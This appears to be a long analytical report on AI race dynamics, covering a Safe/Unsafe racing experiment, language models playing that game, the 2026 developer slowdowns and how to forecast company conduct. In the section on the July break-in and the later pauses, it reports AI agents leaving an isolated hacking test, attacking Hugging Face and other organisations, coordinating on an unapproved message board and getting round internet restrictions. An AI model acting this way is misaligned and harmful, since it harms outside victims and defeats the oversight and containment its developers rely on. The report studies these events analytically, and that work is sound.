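However, real players could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who plays Unsafe just once wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 units in total. In the 90% group, that player has a 10% chance of losing everything, so the average is 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. In the 60% group, the average is 103. Getting slightly ahead of a careful rival was therefore almost as profitable in the 90% group as in the 60% group, which may be why the higher risk made so little difference.

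Similarly, two developers might both prefer mutual care to mutual recklessness, yet each might be tempted to skip one test. An agreement between them would then have to detect small lapses as well as large ones.

### How players responded to each other

Fernández Domingos and Han's exploratory analysis used 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest regression is 0.607, an odds ratio of about 1.8. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

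The regression contains interaction terms, so the 0.607 applies only to players who had themselves just played Safe and whose position in the race was average. For players who had also just played Unsafe, the estimate rises to about 1.0, enough to move a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 73%, though the increase from 0.607 isn't quite statistically significant. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient is only 0.282. That would move 50% to 57%, and the coefficient narrowly misses significance.

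The effect of falling behind depends on what the player did in the previous round, so it is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. The next table shows the regression's estimates for a player who would have a 50% chance of playing Unsafe when level with the rival.

| Previous round | Chance of playing Unsafe when one step behind |
| --- | --- |
| Both played Safe | 57% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% |
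| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% |
| Both played Unsafe | 45% |

Players who fell behind after playing Safe seem to have taken more risk, whereas those who fell behind despite playing Unsafe took slightly less. The 57% is only just distinguishable from 50% (p = 0.048), and the difference is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Without interaction terms, race position has no clear effect.

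These results also don't show that one player's Unsafe move caused the other's. The experimenters set the risk but not the moves, and each move depended on everything that had happened in the race. For example, a player who likes playing Unsafe may have provoked her rival with an Unsafe move two rounds earlier. If the rival then played Unsafe, her next Unsafe move would look like a response, even though she would have made it anyway. Using a computer opponent that follows a random script would solve this problem, and the experiment would be cheap to run.

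### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game: two small ones from OpenAI, three from Google's fast and cheap Gemini Flash line, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each race, copies of one model played against each other.

A model can return a valid move without following the game, so Pham and colleagues first checked for this. The model they tested recalled the rules 97% of the time and always read the payoff table correctly. But its answers were correct only 37% of the time when it had to work out the current state of the race, 22% when it had to update that state after a move, and 17% when it had to calculate the expected payoff.

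This is a useful warning, but the audited model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024, not one of the seven. We don't know how well Claude Opus 5 or the others would have done. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

For each population, Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the next move from the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the risk level and the round number. The third column shows how much the prediction depended on the rival's last move.

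| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move | Strongest predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | Gap between players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | Risk level (see below) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | Gap between players |
| People | 56% | 48% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | Risk level |
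| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | Risk level |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but its moves depended little on what its rival had just done. A comparison of averages alone would not show that the model is a poor substitute for people in studying how one side responds to the other, which is the question that matters most for a race.

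Claude Opus 5's average of 33% is misleading in a different way, because the model played Unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on hardly any when the risk was high. The 43% in the table is an artefact of this pattern, since both players were copies of the same model and the rival's last move therefore reflected the risk level. The model's choices are close to what the payoffs favour for a pair that must pick one strategy for the whole race. They are quite unlike those of people, who played Unsafe more than half the time at every risk level.

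People also varied much more. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, but three of them covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races. Running one model a hundred times therefore doesn't produce the variety of a hundred different decision makers.

Only the two small OpenAI models played in races with more than two players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These figures can't settle the disagreement between economic models over whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players. When everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 unit a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 units a round in a five-player race.

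GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was in last place (33%) than when it was leading (20%), as the theory about falling behind predicts. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, to 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal is mostly selection, because a player who often plays Unsafe moves faster and so tends to be in front. The same problem affects the human data on race position.

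### Giving a language model a company to play

Asking a model in these games what OpenAI or xAI would do might reveal little, because the model's play depends heavily on how the prompt describes the executive. Changing that description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to Unsafe play. So if a researcher tells a model that it runs a cautious company, the model's caution in the game mostly repeats the prompt. This is circular in the same way as explaining a company's careful act by its leader's carefulness.

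*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation, with six AI companies, a regulator, investors, the media and customers interacting over 40 monthly rounds. Language models play each company's strategy team and divide its budget between research, safety and product work, while fixed rules determine sales and accidents. Each team sees only what a real one could plausibly know. The main study is about benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare their models. Keeping the test questions secret usually brought scores closer to what customers experienced, but on a few benchmarks it moved them further away.

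Dave and colleagues say their simulation is meant to generate hypotheses, not predictions, which seems right. It uses the institution as its unit of analysis, as a study of companies should. But prompting a model to act as a strategy team doesn't create the disagreements inside a real one, such as the reported dispute at OpenAI over whether GPT-5.2 needed more work before release.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that language models role-playing in simulated geopolitical crises made choices fairly close to people's, but that nearly all of them matched people less well in later rounds. The models also rarely justified their choices in openly adversarial terms. Both tendencies are worrying for anyone who wants to forecast a contest between rivals several months ahead.

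Testing a simulation against past events is hard because the model's training data may include accounts of them. A correct "prediction" that Anthropic would refuse the Pentagon's demand may only reflect news coverage in that data. A fair test would use decisions that companies made after the training data ends, and the researcher would have to write the prompts before knowing the outcome.

### What carries over to real developers

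Pham and colleagues admit that the game doesn't fully model an AI company, but argue that it is useful because researchers can control the conditions and see how choices change with competition, progress and rivals' earlier moves. Han and colleagues add that data on the real race are hard to get, and that a model can at least show the conditions under which a problem would arise. These are good reasons to run the experiments, but the researchers chose the payoffs, so the results can only show how players respond to a given set of incentives. They can't establish whether OpenAI faces a competitive dilemma or an assurance problem, because that depends on its actual incentives.

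The stakes were also tiny. The prize of 100 units was worth £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2 for about 20 minutes. Some people may have played Unsafe out of curiosity, or Safe because the word sounded better.

A more serious difference is that only a winner in the game could suffer a setback, and it harmed nobody else. The loser kept whatever the rounds had paid. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that at the highest risk, players can even earn more by staying behind on purpose. A developer can't escape an AI disaster by coming second. It is hard to guess which way this difference biases the results, because people may take more care when others would suffer, or less when others bear part of the harm. A version in which a setback also cancelled a donation to charity would help to find out.

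Players saw their rival's last move, earnings and accumulated risk after every round. Developers rarely know how long a rival tested its model, so they may race because they wrongly suspect the rival of carelessness. The finding that people answer an Unsafe move with one of their own looks most relevant to developers, but this secrecy affects how it applies to them. Players also couldn't talk, met only once and had no customers, so the game can't test explanations based on reputation. It also had no government that could make demands.

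Finally, each player was one person with two minutes to decide. In a company, a decision to cut testing passes through managers, lawyers and sometimes a board, any of whom may object. These extra reviewers don't necessarily make companies more careful than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003), a review of decades of laboratory games, found that groups generally compete harder against each other than individuals do. Researchers could run the race with teams of three, or with managers who have had to launch a product against a competitor, without access to a frontier developer.

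If AI developers respond as the volunteers did, a company should be more likely to release a model without a safety report soon after it sees a close rival do so. In April 2025, about three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. To tell whether Google's example made any difference, a researcher would have to check how OpenAI had treated comparable models before Google's release.

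## Testing the explanations on the slowdowns of 2026

In the second half of 2026, several AI developers slowed down although no law required them to. Companies' own decisions might show which incentives developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic face, which experiments with volunteers can't do. The slowdowns are too few and too different from one another to average in an event study. Process tracing suits them better because it tests explanations of a single episode against the detailed sequence of steps that led to the outcome.

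The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of its tests in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. If OpenAI paused because Anthropic had, then Anthropic must have paused first and OpenAI must have known about it. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false, such as a memo in which an OpenAI executive orders the pause because of Anthropic's.

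Failing a hoop test greatly weakens an explanation, but passing one supports it only slightly. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds and thinks the evidence has a 95% chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Finding the evidence raises her confidence in the explanation only to 66%, while not finding it lowers her confidence to 9%. A smoking gun, such as a revealing memo, strongly supports an explanation if found, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. If the memo has a 20% chance of surfacing when the explanation is true and a 1% chance when it is false, finding it raises her confidence from 50% to 95%, while not finding it lowers her confidence only to 45%. Most smoking guns about frontier developers would be in internal files, so it means very little that nobody has produced one.

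### The July break-in and the employees' letter

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Many of them left the test and broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed only after the break-in.

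Other developers had milder incidents. According to KTVU, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked one, and Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google disclosed the break-ins only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. All four companies therefore had some reason to slow down, so it is useful to compare what they did.

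Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development everywhere at once. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The employees did not ask their own companies to slow down, and they wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

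John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would be valuable in an assurance problem. But a competitive dilemma also gives people reason to ask for a common rule, so the letter passes a hoop test for both explanations and doesn't help us choose between them.

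### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since around the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet in six to twelve months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers.

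He proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. The democracies would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step.

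Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. None of the three gave up anything by agreeing. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was either an election stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He probably meant the dare as a taunt, but it is a fair test of the companies' motives, and their later conduct provides some evidence.

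Mark Zuckerberg dissented three days later. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and said Meta had already delayed a Muse model on its own over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September, Meta nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. A company that saw no need to slow down could sign it as easily as one that did, so the signatures are almost no evidence of which companies want to slow down.

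### What stopped and what carried on

The table leaves out Anthropic's withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which followed a government order. It also leaves out Meta's delay, about which little is public beyond Zuckerberg's remark.

| Slowdown | Stated trigger | What stopped | What continued | Who outside could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February to June | Mythos's ability to hack | General release of Mythos | Access for selected users from April | Selected users, in part |
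| OpenAI, August | The break-in and Astra's ability to hack | Some training for two weeks; the largest planned run until 28 August | Preparations for Astra's launch on 3 September | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Anthropic, August | Incidents during its tests | Outside hacking tests; riskier training environments for several weeks | Work on other models | Nobody, as far as is known |
| OpenAI, from late September | Agents that got round restrictions | Training, tests and tool use for its most capable models; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on less capable models | Nobody, as far as is known |
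| Anthropic, from November | No incident; a higher standard | Start of the next model's pretraining; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research; updates to Mythos and Fable | Embedded evaluators, in principle |

OpenAI's first pause affected the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its newest models for release. The company announced the pause on 18 August and launched Astra on 3 September, so it can't have delayed Astra for very long. Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

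Accounts of what triggered OpenAI's second pause differ. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer, and reported that OpenAI paused within hours of disclosing this. If the first account is right, OpenAI acted within days of finding a new fault. If the second is right, OpenAI had known about the problem for some time and paused when the public found out, which looks much more like concern for its reputation. OpenAI's incident log would show which account is right.

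KTVU reports that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost, and in *People must remain in control of the future* Altman and Brockman write only that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman also said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn is consistent with the claim of a real cost, but better products from Google and Anthropic would also have held revenue down.

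### What rivals did next

Competitors kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), and DeepSeek released a test version of its V4 Flash on 21 August, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026). Only DeepSeek's release came after OpenAI made its first pause public, and the three days between them were too short to train a model.

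Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause, and had rolled out four Gemini 4 models by 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The site is partisan, but anyone can check these dates against Google's announcements. Google must have trained at least the first of these models before OpenAI paused. Google therefore didn't hold back finished products when a rival did, but the releases don't show whether it changed the pace of its training.

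Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, just before OpenAI's second pause, and updated Fable and Mythos on 9 November. But by late October it had also decided to delay its next big training run.

### A shared measure of progress

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity so that each could see how far the others had got. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text or code. The log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and a lower value means better predictions.

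The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports figures that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models, measured on parts of its internal code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A later model that scored about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

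Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they reached a milestone in monitoring their models. He did not name the first value or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, a weakness of the measure that Pachocki himself lists in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Two companies could therefore both stop at the agreed limit and continue to race by improving how their models reason. Microsoft's AI chief also objected that developers' scores are not directly comparable, because developers train and test on different data. This is probably why Pachocki wants limits that combine perplexity with other measurements.

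OpenAI's publication of its scores is modest evidence for an assurance problem. A company that would stop if others did has a reason to show its progress, and Pachocki accepted that competitors would learn from the numbers. But OpenAI chose the measure and the data, and figures that suggest rapid progress may also please investors. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the plan.

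OpenAI was asking for shared rules before the July break-in. In November 2025, it said that frontier developers should agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce race dynamics, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. So the break-in can't be the whole reason OpenAI wants shared rules, though it may well be why OpenAI paused without waiting for them.

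Altman and Brockman repeated the proposal on 30 November. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to prove that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. They also admitted that OpenAI doesn't know its rivals' safety standards. This matters for testing the assurance problem, because a company facing that problem would want to know those standards before pausing, and OpenAI seems to have paused in September without knowing them.

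### Anthropic's delay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on the same day. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks did not follow a safety or security incident, or any credible concern that one had occurred. The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, which is how well its behaviour fits what people intend.

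CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models because its tools for detecting misuse weren't good enough, and that it limited its own staff's use of one model. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, but safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

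Anthropic's autumn slowdown is the year's most useful case for testing explanations because it lacks the most obvious cause, a new incident that forced the company to act. OpenAI had to act after its agents attacked another company, but Anthropic had already responded in August to the incidents it disclosed in July, and it says nothing new forced it to slow down in the autumn.

Anthropic decided to delay a pretraining run before it sold any shares to the public, although the essay came out eleven days after its shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October already said the company had recently decided to delay a pretraining run by more than a month. The successive drafts of the registration statement should narrow the date further. If the sentence about the delay is missing from the version that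 reporters saw in late September, Anthropic probably decided in the weeks after OpenAI's second pause.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on whether one counts time or progress. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a complete stop of six weeks would lose about as much progress as a three-month stop would have a year earlier.

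But Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the pause, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of the delay. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait has a larger effect because it slows the use of each new model to build the next one, whereas the six-week pause affects one training run.

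### Three sceptical readings

The first suspicion is that the delay was for publicity. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings have repeatedly come close to product launches and financing events. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss.

Neither observation is strong evidence. Between 1 June and 30 November, Anthropic made its confidential filing, published its registration statement, listed its shares and released new models on at least three dates. A random day in those six months had about a 49% chance of falling within eleven days of one of these six events. As for the share price, Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI added the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which required some funds to buy it.

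If Anthropic had arranged the delay to help sell its shares, we would expect it to have promoted the delay before the sale. Instead, it listed the delay among the risks. This counts against the publicity explanation, but not heavily, because US securities rules discourage companies from promoting themselves during an offering. Anthropic's lawyers might have stopped it from promoting the delay whatever its motive. So the evidence is fairly good that the share sale did not cause the delay, but Anthropic could still have timed the essay for publicity.

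The second reading is regulatory advantage. A company worth over a trillion dollars can afford evaluators, audits and waiting periods more easily than a newcomer can. By Sacks's test, this reading is now somewhat weaker, because both companies slowed down before any law required it. He could reply that six weeks is too short to count.

A draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress is better evidence about what it wants. According to Tech Trenches, the draft leaked in October. Under it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic official soon promised to revise that part, and Amodei opposed broad limits on state laws in his November essay.

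According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok defends the companies against the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. That is a good defense of the essays, but the draft bill was private until someone leaked it. Its terms look more like an attempt to replace stricter state rules with a mild federal one than a barrier against small rivals. Such an attempt wouldn't explain why Anthropic would delay its own training run, but a company could seek a mild rule and delay a run for different reasons.

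A third possibility is that the run would have started late anyway. When OpenAI first paused in August, Siegler (2026) mentioned in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that developers might have run out of computing capacity, or might want to cut spending before going public. Large training runs often slip, and only Anthropic knows how reliable its November date was.

Anthropic's reassignment of staff is evidence against a chip shortage as the explanation. It moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. A chip shortage wouldn't require that, although managers might reassign engineers whom a shortage had left idle. Anthropic is also setting up heavily restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If the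 new run had to wait for those clusters and the builders were late, the same six weeks would count as both a safety delay and an ordinary one.

Tech Trenches goes too far in arguing that nobody outside Anthropic can ever audit these dates. Anthropic has let in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as embedded evaluators, and METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, so it was probably there when Anthropic made the decision. An evaluator with an employee's access should be able to see the old schedule. None of the three seems to have published anything about the schedule yet, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative in its report on the pace of development.

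### Competition and assurance

OpenAI's pauses are limited evidence against the competitive dilemma. Even a company that cared only about profit would stop a training run if its agents were attacking outsiders, because lawsuits and angry customers would cost it more than losing a few weeks of training.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain with the competitive dilemma. The company slowed down without a new incident or an order, while Google was releasing one model after another. The dilemma could still explain this if the delay cost Anthropic almost nothing, but it probably cost some revenue. A model that starts pretraining six weeks late will probably go on sale some weeks late, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models. Lifland's figure of two to three days doesn't show otherwise, because it measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not sales. The competitive dilemma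 is therefore a weaker explanation of Anthropic's conduct, though perhaps not by much. It still fits Google, which endorsed a slowdown in September and then kept releasing models.

The assurance problem does better, but it fits the events only partly. Anthropic delayed its training run after OpenAI had publicly paused, as the explanation requires. However, Google's new models showed that at least one rival was continuing, which should have kept Anthropic going too. Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to OpenAI's restraint.

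Anthropic's earlier position makes the delay more puzzling. According to Fudan University's summary of what appears to be Anthropic's June report on AI that builds itself, one company's pause would achieve much less than a joint one, and any pause should depend on verified pauses by frontier developers in several countries. None of those conditions held in October, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic may see a six-week delay as quite different from a complete pause, and face an assurance problem only about the complete pause. If so, companies will make small sacrifices alone but large ones only together, which would also explain why OpenAI paused for its own safety work but asks for shared standards on anything bigger.

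### Governments, imitation, reputation and conviction

The simple explanation that US government pressure caused the autumn slowdowns fails a hoop test, because there should have been an official demand and none is known. Trump said in September that he would never stifle AI, and the White House Accord sets no limit on speed. Developers may instead have been trying to prevent laws they expected after the November elections, as Berkowitz suggested at the time. This explanation is much harder to test, because a company that fears a future law would behave a lot like one that believes in the law's purpose.

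Imitation explains the companies' language better than their actions. The word "pacing" spread within weeks from the employees' letter to OpenAI's announcements and Amodei's essay, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators on the same day as Anthropic. But the slowdowns had little in common. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and later tool use, Anthropic postponed a pretraining run, and Meta delayed a launch. If the companies had been copying each other because none knew what to do, we would expect their slowdowns to be more alike.

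The reputation explanation does not easily account for work on safeguards that customers can't inspect. OpenAI assigned many engineers to internal security, and Anthropic says that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These efforts count against a narrow version of the explanation, but both companies publicized them, and a public promise about hidden safeguards can improve a company's reputation until someone discovers that it is false.

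The remaining explanation, conviction, fits Anthropic's delay best but needs evidence from before the delay. Some exists from February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, although rivals were preparing launches and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. In October 2026, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos from February to June.

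These cases suggest that Anthropic sometimes accepts a commercial cost for safety, but much of what we know about them comes from Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. A list of only the costly choices would make Anthropic look more consistent than it is.

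Conviction also can't be a fixed trait here, since the same leaders ran both companies before and after the summer. Their estimate of the danger is probably what changed. Amodei says so in his September essay. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman admitted on 30 November that limits on AI were not a natural position for him to be excited about. In the models of an AI race, a higher estimate of the danger would also change a company's incentives.

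Google's case suggests that incidents alone did not change these beliefs. Google had an incident in May and apparently did not slow down. It may have judged the danger differently, or found the incident easier to dismiss because nobody outside the company knew about it until September.

The public evidence can't show whether Anthropic delayed out of conviction or for its reputation, partly because of Amodei's theory of a "race to the top". Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards. By this theory, a careful act influences other companies only if job candidates, customers and journalists hear about it. A company that sincerely believed the theory would therefore publicise the delay as eagerly as one that wanted only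 a good reputation.

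## Predicting what developers will do, and why it is hard

Anyone can fit an explanation to Anthropic's delay now that it has happened. A forecast written down in advance is a fairer test, because nobody can adjust it afterwards. Forecasting a company's conduct takes five steps:

1. Write a question with a deadline and a public test of the answer.
2. Find a base rate, meaning how often such a thing has happened before.
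3. Adjust the base rate, and write down which explanation justifies the change.
4. Record the probability and the date where nobody can edit them later.
5. Score the forecast once the deadline has passed.

### A question that two judges would answer alike

Take the claim that a leading developer will slow down alone. Two judges could disagree about who is leading, whether a late release counts as slowing down, and what "alone" means. A version for 2027 might read:

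> Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind announce in 2027, in a document of its own, that it is postponing or pausing the training of its next most capable model for at least 30 days, mainly for safety or security reasons?

It also needs some fine print:

- A delay that a law, court or official order requires does not count.
- At least one of the other two companies must have announced no such delay in the previous 90 days.
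- The company must state the length of the delay or publish its start and end dates.
- If Anthropic extends its current delay, the extension counts only if it adds 30 days.
- The judges use whatever is public by 31 March 2028.

The 90-day rule replaces the word "alone" because judges could disagree about whether Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was unilateral or a response to OpenAI's pauses. Under the rule, they would count the delay, because Google had announced nothing similar. They would reject OpenAI's two-week pause in August as too short. The strict wording misses some real restraint, such as a company holding back a finished model.

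This question covers what a company announces, not whether the delay is real. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and moved on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Checking whether a delay is real needs a separate question, such as whether an embedded evaluator will confirm the original start date. Forecasting how far a delay sets back dangerous capabilities, which Lifland put at two or three days in Anthropic's case, needs another.

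### From a base rate to a score

One of the three years from 2024 to 2026 had an announcement that clearly meets the test. With so few years, one in three is an unreliable estimate. A common correction adds one hypothetical year with the event and one without it, which gives two in five, or 40%.

Suppose one forecaster thinks the companies' leaders now take the danger more seriously and will keep doing so. She thinks the base rate already reflects this, so she stays at 40%. Another thinks developers face a competitive dilemma and that the incidents of 2026 were exceptional, so he goes down to 10%.

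The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If a developer announces a delay, a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.

| Forecast | Score if a developer delays | Score if none does |
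| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

A delay in 2027 would give the first forecaster the better score, but it wouldn't show that her theory is better. If the true chance was 10%, a delay would still happen in one year out of ten, and the more accurate forecaster would get the worse score that year. Someone who put the chance at 100% because of a coin flip would beat them both, with a score of zero, the best possible.

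Luck matters less over many questions. If the true chance is always either 10% or 40%, it takes about 30 independent questions before the better forecaster has at least a 95% chance of being ahead. Even then, we would be ranking two forecasters rather than two theories, because the competitive dilemma implies only that the chance is below the base rate, and the forecaster had to choose 10%.

### What *AI 2027* predicted about companies

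*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed scenario that follows a fictional leading developer, OpenBrain, month by month. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, but a scenario is not a probability forecast. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that detailed statements are less likely to be true than vague ones but provide specific hypotheses. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of being right about all of them.

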